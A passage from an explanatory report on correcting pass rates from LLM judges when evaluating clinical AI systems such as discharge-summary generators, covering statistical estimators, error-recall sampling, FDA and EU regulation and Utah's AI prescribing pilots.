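Adding 400 verdicts from the judge has nearly doubled the margin. The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the clinicians' labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and does not use the direct evidence that 80% of a random sample was valid. It also divides by J, which widens the margin further. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would remove only the first term and leave a margin of 0.078.

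Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be to help. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of verdicts is unlimited, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected rate to improve on the labels alone at a θ of 0.50, and about 89% at a θ of 0.80. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

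### Which outputs clinicians should label

Some calibration labels are worth more than others. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then dividing the rest of the budget using this approximation:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, the ratio of invalid to valid summaries is 0.49, or about 66 invalid and 134 valid. This split reduces the margin only slightly, from 0.1032 to 0.1026. An even split of 100 each would raise it to 0.108.

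Clinicians can identify invalid summaries only by reading them, and they would have to read about 330 random summaries to find 66 invalid ones. They could then use those 330 to estimate θ directly, with a margin of 0.043. The allocation rule is therefore most useful when a hospital already has labelled outputs. Writing faulty summaries on purpose is quicker, but the judge may detect planted errors more easily than real ones.

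### Using the labels twice

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the clinicians' labels both as evidence about θ and as a check on the judge. It starts with the judge's raw pass rate on the judged outputs, then adds the clinicians' pass rate on the calibration set minus the judge's pass rate on the same set. If the judge had passed 75% of the 400 summaries and 78% of the calibration set, where the clinicians passed 80%, the estimate would be 0.75 + (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.77.

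Plain PPI can also be worse than ignoring the judge, because it gives the verdicts full weight however poor they are. In the example its margin is 0.066. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ (lambda) that depends on how informative the verdicts are:

θ = clinicians' rate + λ × (raw rate on judged outputs − raw rate on calibration outputs)

With m labels in total, the weight that gives the smallest variance is:

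λ = θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)(1 + m/n)]

(0.16 × 0.60) / (0.1716 × 1.5) = 0.37

If the judge passed 75% of the 400, PPI++ would move the clinicians' 80% down by only about one point, to 78.9%. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is this same formula with λ set to 1/J, provided the error rates come from the same calibration set. All four methods therefore differ only in how much weight they give the judge. For the example, the variance is 0.0008 − 0.00096λ + 0.001287λ², which gives these margins:

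| Method | λ | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' labels alone | 0 | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.37 | ±4.9 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | ±6.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | ±10.3 points |

The best use of the judge reduces the margin of error by about half a percentage point. This is a small improvement for 400 verdicts, but they cost little to collect.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, start from a different question: what does a verdict say about the chance that an output is valid? In the calibration set, 92.3% of the summaries the judge passed were valid (144 of 156), and so were 36.4% of those it failed (16 of 44). Their efficient estimator replaces each pass with 0.923 and each fail with 0.364, then averages:

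0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.364 = 0.80

For pass-or-fail verdicts, this method has the same large-sample variance as PPI++ with the best λ, which is the smallest any comparable method can achieve. When the judge gives scores, it can have a smaller variance than PPI++ because it converts each score separately instead of applying a single λ to all of them. This helps if, for example, a rise from 2 to 3 points means much more to clinicians than a rise from 4 to 5.

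Chen and colleagues also prove that with a random calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a larger variance than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as calibration labels. The 90% intervals for Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. They were 0.35 to 0.44 wide for plain PPI, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

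That is clearly better than Rogan–Gladen but not clearly better than the human labels alone. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, and the ordinary formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 for that many. These judges had a J of 0.14 to 0.46, so their verdicts carried little information.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, found an upper limit on what any such method can achieve without bias. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the clinicians' labels and the judge's verdicts on the same outputs, then even unlimited verdicts can make each label worth at most this many labels:

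1 / (1 − ρ²)

The example judge has a ρ² of 0.34, so the limit is 1.5. With unlimited verdicts, 200 labels would be as good as 301 labels without a judge. With 400 verdicts, the 200 labels are as good as 258.

The main theorem covers a judge that is no better than the model it grades, meaning that the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model succeeds. For such a judge, ρ² can't exceed one half, so it can at most halve the number of labels needed. High agreement alone isn't enough, since a judge that passed every summary would agree with the clinicians 80% of the time and save no labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, Rogan–Gladen beats the labels alone only if ρ² is above one half.

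Dorner and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. Using a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than half when the tested model was stronger than the judge.

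The theorem doesn't rule out large savings when checking an output is easier than producing it. Checking may be easier for discharge summaries, because the judge has the record and a list of specific things to look for. The example judge is right more often (86%) than the system is (80%), so the twofold limit doesn't apply to it, but it still saves only a third of the labels. The correlation matters more than whether the limit applies, and the hospital can calculate it from its calibration set.

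For a hospital planning a study, the difference between methods is easiest to see in labels. To get a margin of five points for the example system with unlimited verdicts, it would need:

| Method | Labels needed | Clinician time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | About 490 | 81 hours |
| Labels alone | About 250 | 41 hours |
| PPI++ | About 160 | 27 hours |

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for very small calibration sets. It estimates θ and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range, by default a 75% interval calculated from the labels. This lowered the mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error, by up to about 9%. Dividing the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence, and estimating each group separately, lowered it by up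 to about 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

The method introduces some bias whenever a true error rate lies outside its range. This will be common, because two independent 75% intervals both contain the true rates only about 56% of the time. The method is reasonable for choosing between development versions, where a smaller typical error is worth a little bias, but a hospital that needs a trustworthy interval should be more careful with it.

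### When the labels are old

So far the calibration set has been a random sample of the outputs the hospital wants to know about. Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when it isn't. Suppose the hospital keeps last year's labels, when θ was 0.80, and then starts using the system for more complicated patients, for whom θ is only 0.50. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it passes 60% of the new summaries:

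| Method | Estimate (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% |
| Plain PPI | 62% |
| PPI++ | 73% |
| Last year's labels alone | 80% |

PPI++ does badly because it relies mainly on the clinicians' labels, which describe different patients. Lee and colleagues therefore favour Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues favour PPI++ and the efficient estimator for their lower variance, and leave changes between calibration and test data to future work. The two recommendations don't really conflict, because they assume different things about where the labels came from.

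The assumption behind the Rogan–Gladen result is also strong, because a change that lowers θ will often change the kind of error too. If the complicated patients' summaries fail because of subtle omissions instead of wrong doses, the judge's specificity might fall from 70% to 55%. It would then pass 67.5% of the new summaries, and the formula with last year's error rates would put θ at 62.5%, well above the true 50%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and then combining them.

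Adding more old labels can't fix the problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 288 audited items to correct a comparison between two versions of a system, and got an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points. It notes that a larger audit would narrow the interval but wouldn't show that the audited items' error rates applied to the 300 items in the comparison. A hospital whose patients, system or judge have changed needs at least some new labels. If it can get about 160, it might as well use PPI++ on those and leave out last year's.

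### What goes wrong when J is low

Fiedler proposes checking J before trusting any corrected rate. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, and otherwise the same numbers as in the example, the margins are:

| J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±7 points | ±4.5 points |
| 0.6 | ±12 points | ±5.0 points |
| 0.4 | ±20 points | ±5.3 points |
| 0.2 | ±42 points | ±5.5 points |

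As J falls, Rogan–Gladen multiplies the noise by a larger number. PPI++ instead gives the judge less weight, until the estimate uses only the clinicians' labels. PPI++ is therefore much safer with a poor judge, though the judge then contributes almost nothing.

J has its own margin of error. Estimated from 40 invalid summaries, the example judge's specificity of 70% could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%, so its J of 0.60 could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.75. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals next to any corrected rate.

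### One calibration for two systems

Comparing two systems is harder because the judge's error rates may differ between them. If the hospital has already measured the judge's error rates on its current system, it could reuse them for a new one to avoid paying for more labels. The specificity term in the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula then cancels, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. Any part of the raw difference that comes from the judge treating the two systems differently is also divided by J.

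In the example from the section on bias, both versions have a θ of 0.80, but the judge's leniency towards longer summaries raises the new version's raw rate from 78% to 81%. Correcting that rate with the old version's error rates gives (0.81 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 85%, which increases the false improvement from three points to five.

Fiedler tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. In the shared design, Fiedler measured the judges' errors on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models, as a hospital would when comparing its current system with a new one.

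On the biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen (76.6% against 71.8%). The estimates of that difference, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
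| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared design | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw difference in pass rates, Gemma minus Qwen, was −12.7 points, which already had the wrong sign. Gemma was the better model but looked worse because Mistral Large passed only 74.6% of its correct answers, compared with 98.8% of Qwen's. The shared calibration then divided the difference by Qwen's J of 0.38, which enlarged it to −33 points. Anyone who read only the corrected result and its interval would have been confident that Qwen was far better.

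Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, with an interval that included zero. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size nearly threefold, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. All four intervals came from a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky split may explain much of the error.

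Fiedler's second diagnostic, ΔJ, the difference between a judge's J on the two systems, would have given a warning in biology. It was −0.29 with Mistral Large as the judge and −0.35 with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals were well away from zero. But an acceptable ΔJ doesn't make a shared calibration safe. On the mathematics questions, both intervals for ΔJ included zero, and the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points. The shared calibration still estimated that Gemma was 8.9 or 5.7 points worse, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated differences of less than one point.

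Sometimes a judge's errors on two models cancel, so the difference between their raw pass rates is right even though the rates themselves are wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's. The difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly right, but the models' true accuracies were 33% and 31%. On the engineering questions, the errors cancelled in a similar way when Gemma 4 31B was the judge, and its raw difference was exactly right, while Mistral Large's was eight points too high.

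Fiedler also ran simulations in which J was 0.3 for one system and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest gap, the shared correction had more bias than the raw difference, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. Checking for such a gap requires labels from both systems, so sharing a correction then saves much less labelling. The sensible default is to label outputs from each system and use PPI++. If J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable answer.

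### Repeated runs on the same patients

The formulas above treat every output as coming from a different patient. If the 400 summaries are five drafts for each of 80 patients, the margins will usually be too narrow, for the reason given in the section on repeated runs. For the consistent system from that section, the raw rate's margin would be about 6 points instead of 4, and the Rogan–Gladen margin about 13 instead of 10. These figures assume that the judge's errors on different drafts are independent. If they aren't, the margins would be wider.

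The *bootstrap* handles this without a new formula. It imitates repeating the study by drawing from the data again and again:

1. Draw 80 patients at random from the 80, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all five drafts and their verdicts for each patient drawn.
2. Do the same with the patients in the calibration set, keeping each patient's labels and verdicts together.
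3. Recalculate the raw pass rate, the judge's error rates and the corrected rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the corrected rates is the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a worked example from outside medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on the same scientific paper made the same point, and the study corrected the resulting rates with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The 65,704 pairs came from only 82 papers, so the bootstrap resampled whole papers. It also redrew the judge's error rates, which were estimated from 164 labelled pairs. None of the labelled pairs compared comments from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the same error rates applied to such pairs.

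If some patients appear in both the calibration set and the judged set, the hospital should draw each such patient's data from both sets together. When it compares two systems on the same patients, each draw of a patient should include both systems' outputs. A difficult patient lowers both rates, so much of that variation cancels in the comparison.

Repeated verdicts on one output should count as one result. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge each test answer five times and averaged the five verdicts for each question before any other calculation. Entering them separately would have made the test set look five times as large, and PPI++ would have given the judge too much weight. The calibration answers had one verdict each, which is fine when the test verdicts are averaged but not when they are combined by majority vote, because voting changes the judge's error rates.

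### When clinicians disagree

Every method in this section treats the clinicians' label as the truth. Lee and colleagues suggest that where clinicians persistently disagree, the target may have to be a spread of human judgements instead of a single right answer.

The simplest approach is to repeat the whole correction under each of the earlier rules for combining labels. Suppose two clinicians both accept 148 of the calibration summaries, both reject 28 and split on 24. The judge passes 135, 5 and 16 of these, respectively. The rule then changes the judge's apparent quality as well as θ:

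| Rule for split summaries | Judge's J | θ with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| One rejection makes a summary invalid | 0.51 | 74% ± 5.5 |
| The clinicians discuss them and accept half | 0.60 | 80% ± 4.9 |
| Only two rejections make it invalid | 0.70 | 86% ± 4.2 |

The choice of rule moves the estimate by 12 points, more than the width of any of the three intervals. More labels would narrow the intervals but wouldn't bring the estimates closer together.

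Leaving out the split summaries is worse than any of these rules. It raises J to 0.73, because the remaining summaries are the easiest to grade. The hospital would then correct verdicts on all its summaries using error rates from only the clear-cut ones.

Another option is to count a split summary as half valid. Dorner and colleagues' definitions allow for this by treating the true score as partly random even for a fixed output. θ then means the average share of clinicians who would accept a summary, which is 80% here. PPI++ can use fractional labels directly, but Rogan–Gladen can't, because sensitivity and specificity require every output to be either valid or invalid. This θ suits a hospital where any of its doctors might sign the summary. Two clinicians give only a rough idea of that share for a single summary, and their average describes the hospital's doctors only if the two are typical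 of them.

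## Deciding what the result can support in clinical validation

The hospital's corrected estimate is that about 80% of its system's discharge summaries are valid, give or take five percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a rival system whose summaries are valid only 60% of the time. But the hospital can't use this estimate alone to decide whether summaries can go to patients without a doctor reading them, because it doesn't show how many of the invalid summaries could hurt someone or whether the judge would catch those. How good a judge has to be depends on what happens to an output after it is judged.

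### Six uses, in rising order of risk

| Use of the judge | What evaluators must have shown | Cost of an error | Who must still look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions in development | The judge ranks versions as clinicians do | Some wasted work | Clinicians, at a sample from each version |
| Scoring a public benchmark | Its error rates are similar for all model families | Many buyers choose the wrong system | Clinicians, at a sample from each system |
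| Choosing outputs for clinicians to review | Its error recall and false-alarm rate on real errors | A missed error reaches a patient unread | Clinicians, at every flagged output and some of the rest |
| Monitoring after deployment | Its error rates on current outputs, with regular rechecks | A decline goes unnoticed | Clinicians, at a regular random sample |
| Blocking unsafe outputs unattended | Very high error recall for each type of serious error | Harm to a patient, or no output when one was needed | Clinicians, at blocked outputs and a sample of the rest |
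| Supplying evidence for approval | Independence, and agreement with experts on this product | An unsafe product reaches many hospitals | Independent clinicians and the regulator |

Developers comparing two versions of a model can use a mediocre judge if its error rates are the same for both. The main drawback is that they need a larger sample. The example judge would measure a real gain of five points as three, and it would have to grade about 1,500 summaries from each version before a three-point difference exceeded the margin of error. If the developers still pick the wrong version, a later test with clinicians should reveal the mistake.

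The judge's mistakes have wider effects in a public benchmark, because hospitals may use its ranking to decide what to buy. The judge's version also has to stay fixed so that scores from different years can be compared. Even a perfect judge can't make a benchmark valid if the models saw its questions in training. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) cites a test in which subtle changes to a programming benchmark lowered 51 models' performance by 39.4% on average. A hospital should use a ranking to draw up a shortlist and then test those systems on its own patients.

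Garcia and colleagues, who wrote their paper at the device centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), set two conditions for using a judge to monitor a system after deployment. The judge must first have been shown to replicate human assessment adequately, and it must then be rechecked repeatedly, because any error in the judge carries over into the assessment of the system. Monitoring also requires enough summaries to detect a change. If the share of valid summaries fell from 80% to 70%, the example judge's raw pass rate would fall from 78% to 72%. One week's figure would barely show that decline with 200 summaries a week, because the margin of error is nearly six points, compared with under three points with 1,000.

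A change in the pass rate may also come from the judge, especially if its supplier updates the model. To check for this, the hospital can have the judge regrade the same archive of clinician-labelled summaries every week. If its verdicts change more than they normally do between repeats, the judge has changed.

A hospital needs much stronger evidence before letting a judge block outputs without human review. If a judge catches all 60 serious errors in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%, by a calculation explained below. If 1% of outputs contain a serious error, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 outputs to find those 60, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. The hospital would also need enough examples of each type of error, since a judge that catches wrong doses may overlook missing allergies.

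Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues that shows how uneven this ability can be. Five open-weight judges from around 2024 graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions, and three experts labelled the same answers. On average, the judges matched the experts' median label for 97.6% of answers on agreement with scientific consensus, but for only 70.0% on the extent of possible harm and 68.2% on missing content. They failed only once on 35 answers that were deliberately false but plausible. A judge could therefore do very well in a test with planted falsehoods and still miss dangerous omissions.

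An automatic block is much easier to defend when a clinician still reads every output that passes it. Invalid outputs that the judge misses then leave patients no worse off than they would be without the block, provided the clinician doesn't read less carefully because of it.

### Reading 1,080 outputs to find 90 errors

Most hospitals will be tempted to use a judge to decide which outputs clinicians read. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, and 1% contain a serious error. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The best judge in the German audit also caught 90% of serious errors, with many false alarms.

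| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No serious error | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Clinicians read 1,080 outputs selected by the judge and find 90 errors, while 10 errors go undetected. At ten minutes per output, this takes 180 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for reading everything. In the same 180 hours, they would find about 11 errors in outputs chosen at random, so using the judge lets them find roughly eight times as many errors per hour.

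Only one flagged output in 12 contains a serious error, though, and a clinician who has just dismissed 11 false alarms may skim the next one. If clinicians recognize only 90% of the flagged errors, they find 81, and the other 19 reach patients.

The clinicians' workload hardly changes when the system improves. If only 0.1% of outputs contained a serious error, the judge would still flag 1,008 outputs (9 real errors and 999 false alarms), so clinicians would read 112 outputs for every error they found. The hospital could raise the threshold for a flag, but it would miss some of the nine real errors.

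Lowering the threshold gives clinicians more outputs to read. Suppose it raised the judge's error recall to 95% and its false-alarm rate to 20%. Clinicians would then read 2,075 outputs instead of 1,080 and find five more errors, or about 33 extra hours of reading per additional error. That much time may be justified to catch a tenfold overdose but not a missing follow-up date, so the hospital should set the threshold separately for each type of error.

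Flags also leave a record that a patient's lawyer could use. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults considered a malpractice claim against a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleeding. Support fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The AI in the experiment read scans, but a clinician who overrules a judge's flag could be in a similar position. A hospital therefore has good reason to document how often its judge raises false alarms, which in this example is 11 flags out of 12.

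### Estimating how many errors escaped

In practice, the hospital wouldn't know that the judge missed ten errors, but it can estimate the number by having clinicians read a random sample of the 8,920 outputs that the judge passed. If they read 1,000 and find one serious error, the estimated rate is 0.1%, or about nine missed errors in all. Since the judge caught 90, its estimated error recall is 90 out of 99, or about 91%.

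One error is very little to go on, and often the clinicians will find none. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. This is the *rule of three*, which gives a 95% upper limit.

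| Outputs read, no serious errors found | Highest plausible rate | Highest plausible number of escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 268 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 54 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

A sample of 100 with no errors is therefore nearly worthless here, because it is consistent with up to 268 escaped errors, when the judge caught only 90. A sample of 1,000 with no errors is more useful, since it puts the judge's error recall at 77% or higher (90 out of 117). But if ten errors had escaped among the 8,920 outputs the judge passed, a sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 30% of the time. Finding one error in the sample raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which allows for up to 42 escaped errors with a sample of 1,000.

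The rule works only if the sample is random and the clinicians recognize every serious error they read. Repeated drafts for one patient don't count as separate outputs. If the hospital reads extra outputs because repeated runs disagreed on them, it has to weight the results to estimate the overall number of escapes.

The hospital should report the escapes separately, because errors this rare barely affect the overall rate.

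### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

FDA has directly addressed automated grading only in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026. The paper states that it is not draft or final guidance and doesn't communicate what evidence the agency expects in future applications. There is therefore no official minimum error recall, kappa or number of runs for a judge or a system.

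FDA wants whoever grades a device's outputs to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model, according to passages quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). This "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". The wording does not rule out language-model judges, but on a plain reading it would exclude the Mayo Clinic design, in which Google's Gemini graded an assistant that also ran on Gemini. It would allow a judge from another company, even though judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

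Innolitics adds that developers must validate the judge on outputs that people have also graded. The advice is sensible, but it is the consultancy's own reading, not a quotation from FDA. Innolitics builds such judges for device makers and since 2024 has urged FDA to accept them.

One of the discussion paper's ten proposed areas of testing is robustness, reliability and reproducibility, which includes repeated runs, reworded questions, reordered inputs and long conversations. The tests would apply to the finished product as people will use it, not to the language model alone. FDA would also count excessive caution as an error, so a system that sent everyone to the emergency department would do badly.

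These tests would only be the first step. FDA then lists five ways to confirm a device's performance clinically, in rising order of rigour:

1. Run it on past patients' data.
2. Run it on current patients without letting its outputs affect their care.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians grade its outputs on real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study.

When a question has no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The choice could decide the result, because a device as good as a median clinician will still disagree with the panel fairly often, as individual clinicians do.

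FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, and asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do part of that monitoring. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, partly because a pre-approval study tests one version on one group of patients. It proposes comparing a device's outputs each night with a language model's answers, which could reveal that a supplier had changed the underlying model without notice.

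By the rule of three, a study of 300 patients with no serious errors still leaves a rate of up to 1% plausible. If 10,000 patients used the device in its first month, as many as 100 could experience a serious error while the monitoring was still collecting evidence. That risk might be acceptable for advice about a mild rash but not for treating a stroke. FDA's proposal similarly raises its requirements with a device's independence and the consequences of a wrong output.

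The discussion paper came out of a November 2024 meeting of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers. FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) list the topics as evaluation before approval, risk management, and monitoring after approval. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Aldo Badano of FDA told the committee that open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard even to define what a product is for. He also said that generative AI worsens problems such as invented content and the diversity of test data.

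FDA has few precedents. After the discussion paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to a possible exception, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, with widely differing advice, so formal rules may take some time.

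European law is more binding but less specific. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside assessment. Their makers must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and provide for human oversight. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires software to be designed for repeatability and reliability in line with its intended use. Neither law mentions language-model judges or specifies how much two runs may differ. A maker could reasonably argue that differently worded summaries meet the repeatability requirement if their clinical content is the same, but it would have to define "the same" and measure whether the summaries meet that definition.

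In 2024, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator work out together how to test new AI devices. They can settle which evidence suits a particular product, but that doesn't set a general rule on automated grading.

TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, recommends that researchers describe the model's version, prompts and settings. If grading requires subjective interpretation, they should also report the assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement. The guideline has no separate item for a judge's sensitivity and specificity, so a study could follow it without reporting what readers need to correct the raw pass rate.

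### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a different approach, in which physicians do the checking and gradually do less of it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review in October, reported that the state had allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne.

In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and physicians review them afterwards until the 500th patient. After that, they check only a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, with daily reviews. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) counts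 prescriptions instead of patients. These differences would affect any error rate calculated from the pilot.

The task is much narrower than writing a discharge summary. The system assesses structured clinical data and photographs of the patient's face, then chooses from treatments approved in advance. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. Because there are only a few possible outputs, a physician can check each one quickly, and a wrong choice will usually do limited harm.

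Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with as many as 20 of the first 500 prescriptions. The agreement rate doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were or whether patients' skin improved. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. The weekly samples will lower that limit slowly. At 20 prescriptions a week with no serious errors, physicians would need about six months to get from 500 to 1,000 and halve the limit to 0.3%.

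A hospital that copies this design should base each step on results as well as numbers. For example, it could return to requiring approval of every output after a single serious error.

Under the state's contract with the company, permission isn't proof of safety. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that it isn't an endorsement and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. It also provides for outside auditors to validate the results using de-identified data.

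An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, reduces physician review separately for each class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class and then a random sample of about 10%. This design is better for finding rare errors, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is little evidence of how the AI will perform with insulin. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 250 renewals, an error rate of up to 1.2% remains plausible for that class.

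Even so, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That answered the immediate safety concern but did not settle what should happen once physicians stop approving each renewal.

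In November 2026, the office that oversees these pilots published a draft law on that question. According to Nonalgorithmic, "meaningful review" under the draft means that a clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. Review doesn't count if it covers only a sample, happens afterwards, or is done by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time. A system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's.

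Under that definition, if a hospital sent treatment decisions to patients and had clinicians read only the ones a judge flagged, it would not have meaningfully reviewed the other 8,920 in the earlier example. Clinicians could estimate how often those decisions were wrong by reading a random sample, but that wouldn't protect the patients whose decisions nobody read.

### Would anyone check otherwise?

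Supporters of judges argue that the realistic alternative is often no checking at all. Reading all 10,000 outputs in the example would take a full-time clinician most of a year. Garcia and colleagues point out that a judge can detect a decline in performance or a bias more readily than occasional planned reviews can. In a test that Genovese and colleagues describe, using a GPT-4o judge to help evaluate 94 sets of medical questions and answers cut the time from about six hours to 35 minutes. The judge also flagged mistakes that a human reviewer had missed, such as drugs that don't treat asthma in an answer about asthma.

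They can also point out that human evaluation is less reliable than people assume. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 healthcare studies in which people graded models' answers. Panels generally had five members or fewer, many studies used rubrics their own researchers had devised, and definitions of the same quality varied considerably. A well-tested language-model judge may be more consistent than such a panel, but testing it requires clinicians.

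Opponents reply that an inexpensive check can create false confidence. Genovese and colleagues say judges should support human evaluation, not replace it, and warn that a model that can write a flawed recommendation may also endorse one. Garcia and colleagues see advantages in using judges for monitoring, but conclude that they could only complement human evaluation where safety is critical. Neither judges nor expert graders measure what happens to patients. A discharge summary can satisfy every item in a rubric and still confuse the person who has to follow it. Only a study that tracks patients after discharge would show whether the system reduces medication errors or readmissions.

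Using a judge that directs clinicians to 90 errors in 180 hours is far better than having them read outputs at random or not at all. But the lower cost doesn't justify giving up reading a sample of the outputs the judge passes, because that sample is the hospital's only direct evidence about the errors the judge misses. Claims about patients' health need outcome data, whether a model or a clinician grades the outputs.

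### What a report should contain

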